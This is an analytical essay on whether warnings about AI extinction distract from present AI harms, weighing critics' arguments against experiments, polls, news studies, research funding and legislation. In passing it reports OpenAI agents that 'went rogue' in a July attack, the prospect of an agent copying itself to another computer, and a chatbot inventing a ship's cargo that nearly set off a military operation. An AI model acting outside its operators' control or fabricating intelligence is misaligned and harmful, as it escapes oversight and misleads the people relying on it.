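Three days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which refers to their 2021 paper warning about the harms of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. This was a little unfair, since the letter asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs. Their larger complaint was that visions of utopia or apocalypse lead people to trust AI systems too much and to blame the systems for what their builders have done. They wanted laws that would make companies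 disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products produce.

In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, found this stunning. She replied in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that present harms can be existential for those who suffer them, disproportionately Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers. She also complained that Hinton had not supported Google colleagues who took risks to raise such concerns years earlier.

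Whittaker used "existential" to mean a threat to an individual's existence, whereas Hinton meant a threat to everyone's. Joy Buolamwini similarly applied "x-risk" to people whom automated systems already harm in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023). Swoboda and colleagues object that she moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. The broader meaning makes a fair moral point about whose lives count, but it obscures a difference that matters for policy, because a society can compensate someone for a wrongful arrest but nobody would be left to compensate after extinction.

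Other academics thought the warnings were bad science. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that people should recognise when someone dresses up science fiction as science. The day after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that the executives who had signed it should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. This is a fair challenge to the executives, although someone who expected the danger to come from much later systems could have signed without contradiction.

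In June the editors of *Nature* urged readers, in the headline of an editorial, to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In Swoboda and colleagues' summary, the editors argued that the doomsday story encourages countries to race one another, helps companies attract investment and resist regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. They also feared that the race would produce new military technology and make a catastrophic war more likely.

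The linguist Emily Bender, who had worked with Gebru on both texts, and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They described company research on extinction as pseudoscience that misdirects regulators, and urged policymakers to rely on scholarship about actual harms, such as the intensified policing of Black and Indigenous families.

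People with very different aims soon took up the argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, likewise contrasted doomsday scenarios with immediate and tangible risks. Gebru wanted governments to look at present harms so that they would regulate companies like Meta. But a company can use the same argument to oppose a bill about catastrophic risk without supporting any other bill. Meta opposed a bill of this kind in California in 2024.

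### The critics of September 2026

Coxon's resignation set off a second round of this debate. Two days later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that many people at the AI companies share his fears. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that a decade of such warnings had mainly made those companies richer and more powerful. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour called Coxon and Hubinger's message a sales pitch, though he also believed they were sincere. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) credited both men with good faith too.

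These concessions make the argument harder to rebut. In 2023 Bender and Hanna called the warnings a "maneuver", which suggests a plan, so someone who gave warnings but gained nothing from them would be a counterexample. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Coxon said he was a counterexample because he had left before his Anthropic shares vested. But his finances are irrelevant to Lennard's version of the argument. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that, whatever executives believe, extinction talk is a "highly convenient" way for them to avoid dealing with known harms.

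Lennard also found the timing suspicious, because the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The July attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei cited, is a simpler explanation.

Branko Marcetic took a milder position in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He thinks that people should investigate the July attack and worry about superintelligence, but that fixating on future agents makes them forget the damage that flawed systems do now. In his first example, which CNN reported, an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot falsely included components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials checked the report and called off the operation. Marcetic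 notes that a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear. His example of a neglected present harm therefore also shows how AI might cause a global catastrophe without being superintelligent.

Some critics saw a deliberate strategy. In May 2026, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (Tech Policy Lab, 2026) quoted Bender's view that companies were telling the public to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. In October, *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (Goodman, 2026) reported that the technology journalist Paris Marx blamed a mix of science fiction and delusion. In an interview, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru described the message as a code, which she read as executives promising utopia if they control the technology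 and apocalypse if anyone else does.

### Four claims under one name

The word "distraction" covers at least four claims, and each of them could be true if the other three were false.

The most literal version of the argument is that attention is finite and extinction talk takes some of it away from present harms. Buolamwini wrote that putting hypothetical harms first shifts resources and legislators' attention. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) adds that the extinction threat misdirects the industry's opponents as well as its regulators. To establish this, a critic has to know what people would otherwise have focused on. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on welfare algorithms, but it might otherwise have chosen a topic unrelated to AI, such as fisheries. Public concern is even harder to treat as fixed, since a frightening story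 about AI may lead people to read other stories about AI.

Another claim is that companies promote extinction talk because it earns them money or favourable rules. The argument about money relies on what Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, calls "criti-hype", criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On this account, saying that a machine could end the world makes it sound worth a large investment. Seymour adds that founders can use the danger to justify building the machine themselves, by saying that less careful people will otherwise build it first.

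The financial evidence is mixed. Marcus says venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone predicts doom, but investment was also growing because the products were improving. Lennard concedes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. Gebru told Duran that the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to go public. Two weeks later Anthropic went public, in what the Associated Press called the biggest stock-market debut ever. The warnings hadn't scared investors away, but that doesn't show they attracted any.

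The political version of the argument is about regulatory capture. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argues that executives present faulty products as all-knowing and superintelligent, then lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing law. A government that believes only a few companies understand the danger may well let those companies write the rules. Two days before the interview, Donald Trump and a group of executives including Musk, Zuckerberg and Amodei signed safety standards at the White House. Goodman reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026) that the standards were voluntary, which fits Gebru's account.

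By November Amodei was proposing binding legislation, which fits the accusation of regulatory capture less well. A company might still want such a law if its rivals would find compliance harder. People who make the accusation also want different policies. David Sacks made it in September while arguing against a coordinated slowdown, whereas Gebru wants courts to apply the law to these companies more strictly. Agreeing that the companies seek capture therefore doesn't settle whether they need more regulation or less.

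Many critics also claim that extinction talk makes AI look more capable than it is. Bender and Hanna compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls and denied that they could reason. That denial was already a strong claim, and AI's recent mathematical proofs have made it untenable. Seymour argues, more subtly, that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that people who fear AI mistake a regularity in its output for a cause inside it. But a thermostat still keeps a house warm, and Bostrom's argument requires goals only in that sense.

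A weaker version of the credibility claim still holds. Exaggeration can hurt people even when the technology is impressive, because a system that can prove a theorem can still invent a ship's cargo. But the argument lacks evidence that fear of extinction causes the misplaced trust. Marcetic relays CNN's account of the ship, which attributes the error to young analysts who rely too much on chatbots and a Pentagon in a hurry to adopt them. Ordinary advertising and daily convenience could explain both.

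Ball also worries that the language used to describe AI agents shifts blame away from the company that built them. News reports said OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", and the outside investigators wrote about the agents' workstreams and recruiters. Ball cites Melanie Mitchell, who blamed OpenAI's poor security. His criticism is fair to the news coverage but less fair to the investigators, because engineers need to know how the agents divided up the work to prevent a repeat.

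The last of the four claims is that treating superintelligence as the main danger from AI gives authority to the people who build it. Claimants and workers have at least as much to contribute if the main danger is a bad benefits decision or a punishing quota. Gebru and colleagues wanted a say for migrants at digitally monitored borders, moderators with PTSD, artists and gig workers. Whittaker told Context in June 2023 that meaningful regulation would come from the people most at risk of harm.

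There is good evidence that executives have this kind of authority. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were among those who briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Ball describes the American senator Bernie Sanders telling the BBC that anyone who ignored the experts would be a "moron". Marcus replies that people at AI companies can testify to what their colleagues think, but have no special knowledge of war or politics, and a forecast of human extinction requires some of both. The people Whittaker has in mind also have limited expertise. A moderator in Nairobi knows better than any engineer what 50 seconds per video does to a person, but she can't learn from that experience whether an AI agent can copy itself to another computer. Neither kind of knowledge determines how much risk a society should accept, which is a reason to involve people who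 have no expertise.

### The argument as premises

Swoboda and colleagues made the most careful attempt to test the distraction argument. They reconstruct it in two premises. The first is that extinction talk has four effects on investment and politics, and the second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from present harm. For each effect they ask whether it happens, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract people.

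| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT probably increased both the investment and the worry | Not necessarily. Money can support work on both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly. Academics and civil-society figures also signed the extinction statement | Unlikely. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries | It could |
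| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence. Google's chief executive called biased output from its own image generator unacceptable | Unlikely. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI used contracts to stop staff warning regulators about risks | Somewhat, if companies also play down present harm |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Doubtful. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes | Doubtful. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

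They reject the second premise because attention need not be zero-sum. Someone who worries about extinction has to consider many routes to it, and may notice other harms while doing so. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data might reduce discrimination but do nothing about loss of control.

Much of this is persuasive, especially the point about ChatGPT. Critics who observe that money and warnings increased together have not shown that the warnings brought in the money.

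Some of the replies are less convincing now, though. Swoboda and colleagues finished their paper in January 2025 and relied on examples from the previous two years. One was Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, but Trump revoked it that same month. Their explanation for the prominence of executives also looks weaker. They point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. But AI executives addressed the Security Council in September 2026 because they were talking about danger, so in that case extinction talk seems to have helped them get a hearing.

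The Google example is also weak. Google took its image generator offline after the tool embarrassed the company in front of its own customers, which shows that Google responds when a fault threatens its brand. Content moderators and people who are wrongly arrested are not customers and cannot put the same pressure on a company. California's governor did not ignore present harm, since he signed some laws against deepfakes, but he might have signed stronger ones if nobody had been talking about catastrophe.

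More fundamentally, the reconstruction makes the whole argument depend on distraction. The *Nature* editors objected to a narrow group dominating the debate, which is a complaint about democracy as well as attention. Even if executives used their influence to pass excellent laws on hiring software, Whittaker could still object that the people subject to the software had no part in writing the laws. Swoboda and colleagues don't answer that complaint by showing that the group's dominance would not lead to distraction.

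One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter provoked much of the original criticism. His affiliation is relevant, but it doesn't make the paper's reasoning wrong, and readers can check that reasoning for themselves. Swoboda and colleagues conclude only that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", which is different from false. A lack of evidence means little when few people have looked for any, but critics who assert that extinction talk distracts the public still have to show that it does.

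### Replies from people who fear extinction

The most common reply is that people can worry about both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for discussing present harms alongside extinction, and suggested that fixing current problems could help prevent later ones. *Can Humanity Survive AI* records a favourite analogy, posed as a rhetorical question: does campaigning against long-term climate change dangerously distract people from air pollution and oil spills?

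The analogy works best where one policy addresses both problems. Burning less coal slows climate change and cleans the air. Some AI policies, including outside audits and liability for damage, also address both problems, but others do not. A limit on training the most powerful models would not have helped Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested after a face search. So Brauner and Chan are right that the two concerns are compatible, but a legislature with time for one bill may still have to choose between them.

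Two researchers are counterexamples to the idea that fear of extinction makes people indifferent to everything else. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, and he still ranks extinction as the greater danger. Sam Bowman, a professor of AI who signed the extinction statement, has also done research to reveal and reduce bias in algorithms. But they are only two people, and both know far more about AI than the average voter or senator, whose attention the critics are worried about.

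The journalist Kelsey Piper argues that self-improving AI would worsen the harms that critics name. If she is right, critics have their own reasons to care about it. Gebru and colleagues objected in 2023 to a few companies holding so much power, and a company whose models could improve themselves without outside help would probably hold more. Her argument depends on rapid self-improvement actually happening. It also gives no reason to delay rules on present harm, since a country that can't make an insurer explain a refusal today is unlikely to manage it when the software is much more capable.

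### When motive counts as evidence

People who fear extinction also reply that a speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Critics need this principle too. Meta had an obvious interest in the distraction argument when Clegg was using it, and if a speaker's interest could refute a claim, Gebru's argument would have been refuted along with Clegg's.

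The critics' best answer is that motive matters when outsiders can't check the evidence. Bender and Hanna pointed out that nobody could test whether GPT-4 solved problems that weren't in its training data, because OpenAI would not disclose the data. In June 2026 Gebru told Satyanarayana that her field was "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that researchers neglected basic practices such as proper documentation (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026). Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at his figure of more than 10%, so the public has only his word for it.

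A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Imagine a listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A disinterested expert would give a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe. After hearing the warning, the listener should put the chance of danger at

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Now the warning comes from a company that likes to sound powerful and would give it 60% of the time even if the model were safe. The same formula gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. The company's warning is much weaker evidence, but the listener should still be slightly more worried than before hearing it. If the company would give the warning equally often whether or not the model was safe, the chance would stay at 10%. Even when the company has a suspicious motive, its warning should lower the listener's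 estimate of the danger only if the company would be more likely to give it when the model was safe.

The less outsiders can check a claim, the more its maker's motives therefore matter. Anyone with the right training or software can check a mathematical proof without trusting the company whose model produced it. Outside investigators read the records of the July attack, so their account is far better evidence than a resignation post, although OpenAI supplied the records. Hubinger's probability and the industry's promises are the hardest to check, and Ball is consistent in criticising the promises too. He mentions Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, and says it leaves people who develop drugs staring into the distance.

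### Does present harm distract from catastrophe?

Price and Connelly (2023) make the reverse accusation in *Nature and the Machines*, objecting to critics who want to push existential risk aside, or into the distant future, to make room for more immediate problems. Price thinks larger disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, so he considers sidelining existential risk the more dangerous mistake.

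The reverse charge, that talk of present harm distracts from extinction, accurately describes what some critics want. The headline in *Nature* was a call to stop talking about doomsday, whereas Brauner and Chan did not ask anyone to stop talking about bias. But after September 2026 it would be hard to argue that the critics had succeeded. Anyone who makes the reverse charge also has to meet the same standard as the original, by showing that time spent on wrongful arrests would otherwise have been spent on extinction risk.

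Some people who fear extinction have come close to dismissing any smaller harm. Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human and AI could. By that standard, almost no documented harm could compete for attention, however certain or easy to prevent. The standard also ignores how much good work on each problem would do. For example, changing a police rule about face searches may do more measurable good in a year than another conference on superintelligence.

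The California bill that Meta opposed is the clearest case in which attention to other risks may have displaced a law on catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones, which might be just as disruptive. He also feared that it would burden the state's AI companies, and it isn't clear which reason mattered more to him. A year later he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk.

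## Evidence on whether it distracts

The distraction hypothesis, the testable form of the distraction argument, is that more exposure to talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms or action on them. A full test would have to measure what individuals worry about, what the media cover, where money goes and which laws governments pass. These may not change together. For example, voters might care as much as ever about biased hiring software while their parliament neglects it.

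The best evidence is about individuals, because researchers can show extinction warnings to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups, but they can't run the same experiment on a parliament.

### Three experiments with headlines

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

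One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

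Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. They used all three measures in the third experiment.

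The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares these ratings with the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
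|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce a difference of that size, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The adjustment makes the test stricter because anyone who tests dozens of hypotheses will get a few striking results by luck.

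Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The decrease, which fits poorly with the paper's title, came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have a smaller impact. It missed the usual threshold for statistical significance by 0.001. It was also larger than the 0.31-point rise that extinction headlines produced in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, measured on a scale of the same length.

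The third experiment did not replicate the drop of 0.42 points. Judging by its p-value, the true effect there probably lay between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely as a general rule, although a small one remains possible. The two experiments also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in the second were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen immediate harm, whereas the Americans in the third rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair conclusion and more cautious than "do not distract".

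In the third experiment, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even right after reading about extinction. They rated the impact of the two about equally. When Hoes and Gilardi write that people are "much more concerned" about immediate harms, they mainly mean that people think those harms are more probable, which is unsurprising because some have already happened.

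At least one prominent critic of AI hype, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, had already given up the distraction argument when the paper was published. He admitted then that he had been wrong, and said that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons.

### What five headlines can't show

Participants in these experiments read for a few minutes and then answered a questionnaire about immediate harms. This is a weakness, because a distracted person doesn't think about job losses or biased software at all, and the questionnaire made every participant think about them. The experiments can test whether extinction headlines make present harms seem less serious to people who are considering them, but not whether someone who reads about extinction every week for three years stops noticing other stories.

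The experiments also provide no direct evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) counts them as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats effects on public agendas, funding and regulators as open questions. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

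Longer exposure seems to move opinion about extinction further. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a one-hour event at Harvard. Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and took questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

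These people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the two researchers was the speaker, so the size of the shift means little for the general public. The surveys didn't include questions about wrongful arrests or automated firing, but adding them to a similar study would show whether an hour of extinction arguments changes concern about those harms.

### Which warnings make people act

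Campaigners care more about whether people will act on a risk than about how they rate it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the message in each set that was most likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a politician, and the one that was least likely to.

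Jobs ranked first on average, followed by children, and existential risk ranked last. Most demographic groups ranked it last or second to last, and its highest rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and can't relate a machine takeover to their own lives, but acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

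Because the method forces a choice, someone who would sign petitions on all six themes still has to put one last. The ranking therefore can't show that extinction messages leave people unmoved, or that they weaken the other messages. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and one odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental-health average.

The researchers work for organisations that want the public to press for stricter AI rules, including rules against catastrophe, and they recommend building that support by emphasising everyday harms. Their finding suits that strategy, though it must also have disappointed some of their allies, who had spent years warning about extinction directly.

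If the ranking is right, talk of extinction is a poor way to distract the public, because most people would sooner act on something else. It might still take up the attention of ministers, who don't set their priorities solely by public demand. The ranking also predates September 2026, when Coxon's post reached a far larger audience than earlier warnings had, although viewing a post takes less effort than writing to a politician.

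Opinion polls are consistent with the experiments. A June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls, with little sign of growth. In August 2025 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans feared AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Worry about jobs was therefore still widespread after more than two years of prominent extinction warnings. But when the June survey asked people to name important problems unprompted, AI came well below war, climate change and unemployment, so neither kind of AI harm was close to being the top concern.

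No published poll seems to have used the same respondents or the same questions to measure concern about both kinds of harm before and after September 2026. Without such a poll, nobody can say how that month's warnings affected concern about present harm. The polling on data centres that journalists cited at the time shows strong feeling about a local problem, but not whether the warnings strengthened or weakened that feeling.

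### News, podcasts and searches

Extinction has received less news coverage than critics of extinction warnings feared. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to identify AI harms in English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, 7.2% covered existential risk, compared with 13.0% for discrimination and bias, 13.6% for privacy and 25.3% for economic harms. Of the six broad categories they compared, only environmental harm got less coverage than existential risk, at 1.9%.

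These figures count against the idea that coverage of extinction crowded other harms out of the news, but they have limits. Paywalls and dead links kept nearly three-quarters of the articles out of the sample, and the model put about 15% of test items into plainly wrong categories. More importantly, one total for 34 months can't show whether stories about bias became rarer in the weeks when extinction was in the headlines, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. Many articles on economic harm are also about jobs that AI might take in future, so the category is not a count of documented harm.

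Even the category "discrimination" can mislead, because it covers different kinds of complaint. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a follow-up on six countries, compared American outlets by political leaning. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of the right-wing outlets' articles on AI harms and 24.9% of the left-wing outlets'. The right-wing stories included complaints that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT favoured the left. The left-wing stories included reports of mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Adding these stories together therefore doesn't show how much attention wrongful arrests receive.

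Coverage is different when people in the technology industry talk to each other. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, 120 about employment and 98 about human relationships. The guests are often researchers and executives who later advise governments, so a podcast may influence policy more than a newspaper with a larger audience.

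Koçak and colleagues also found that optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and much less about values. That may explain why arguments about distraction are so hard to settle. Someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero will regard any time spent on it as wasted, whether or not it reduces coverage of bias, while someone who puts the chance at 10% will think the podcast's priorities are about right.

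Internet searches roughly measure what people look for unprompted. In late 2023 a researcher in AI governance, who described himself as closer to the extinction camp than to its critics, used Google data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects. He controlled for general interest in AI, which raises interest in all of them. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, and of 0.4 for Emily Bender, but a fall of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics". For most subjects he could not distinguish the effect from zero. He also found that several prominent critics, including Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings of spring 2023.

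He rightly called this weak evidence. His model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, but a single television interview in which Bender attacked the doomsayers would affect both. The extra interest may also have come from the quarrel itself. Journalists who write about extinction often call a critic for the other side. This gives the critic an audience, but she ends up talking about extinction when she could have been talking about welfare algorithms.

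Later search data suggest that a documented harm can attract attention independently of talk about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, with a small peak around the extinction statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when Adam Raine's death was in the news, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time after years near zero.

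### Research papers and grants

The strongest figures for the critics come from academic conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Papers on AI safety grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, but their share at the mainstream technical conferences fell to 4.2%. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

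Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics, and safety papers do now outnumber ethics papers. But the number of ethics papers also rose, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, because the conferences nearly tripled in size. Safety may still have attracted young researchers who would otherwise have chosen ethics. Silva acknowledges that the lack of papers on race is partly due to the classification, which normally counted research on social bias as ethics.

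The same data make it hard to blame extinction talk for the growth. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. A company needs that work to sell a chatbot, even if nobody there worries about extinction. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with scheming models, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or keeping control of AI.

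AI safety and AI ethics are largely separate fields, which matters if one is growing much faster. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies this separation by mapping co-authorship among 4,564 researchers. Where researchers in the two fields rarely collaborate, a grant to one field is unlikely to pay for much work in the other.

Foundations kept funding the best-known critics after the warnings of 2023, and some grants grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than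 $200 million for work on current harms, and in October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to make AI serve people and communities.

Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 money may reflect decisions made before the warnings. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals in February 2025. No one seems to have published a current total for both sides, and any total would depend on where its compiler counted outside audits or research on deception, which serve both. The known grants show that funding for the critics didn't collapse, but the critics might have received more if extinction had stayed a minority interest.

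### Laws and regulators

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 gave the critics some of their best evidence. Of its four discussions of risk, three concerned subjects close to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that an international summit should deal with international dangers and that other bodies were already handling bias. That division of work is reasonable if the other bodies do handle it.

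The American government's main response that autumn did not fit the critics' account. Joe Biden's executive order covered present harms such as bias and also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including the reporting rules, which should have survived if talk of extinction had secured rules on that risk at the expense of rules on other harms.

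Since then, British and American policy has favoured security risks over social harms such as bias and misinformation. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and added a team on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child abuse. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the US standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, and for tests of whether powerful models could help with weapons or hacking.

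Both countries dropped present harms such as bias from their agendas but kept some catastrophic risks, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. But most of the officials responsible did not fear extinction. The Trump administration was removing diversity programmes across government, including from departments that had nothing to do with AI. Its interest in weapons and hacking is to be expected of any government that cares about national security. Extinction researchers may have helped by developing the tests, but an administration whose officials mocked Coxon's warning is unlikely to have dropped bias because it was worried about superintelligence.

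The European Union's AI Act is harder to judge. The duties it places on makers of general-purpose models, including duties to reduce "systemic" risks from the most powerful ones, began to apply in August 2025. Its rules for software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, which are the rules closest to the Dutch benefits scandal, were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission moved to postpone them by up to 16 months. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that European business faced too much red tape. Neither reason concerns extinction. The Act's bans on a few practices, such as social scoring and collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases, also took effect before any of these rules.

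The argument that it distracts is stronger inside the companies. Silva points out that most AI developers' published safety frameworks require them to act when a model comes close to helping with weapons or cyber-attacks, or to escaping control. Except at NVIDIA and Cohere, the frameworks have no equivalent trigger for discrimination. Researchers who worry about catastrophe did much to shape these documents, so here their priorities helped decide what "safety" means. Companies without a discrimination trigger can still deal with bias under another policy, but they have made no comparable public promise about when bias would lead them to hold back a model.

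Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of American AI policy to the technology lobby and the Trump administration's outlook, and events in the states support them. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI, then postponed it after businesses complained about the cost. In December 2025 Trump ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws, singling out Colorado's. But Illinois has made it illegal for employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to its users a month after Coxon's resignation.

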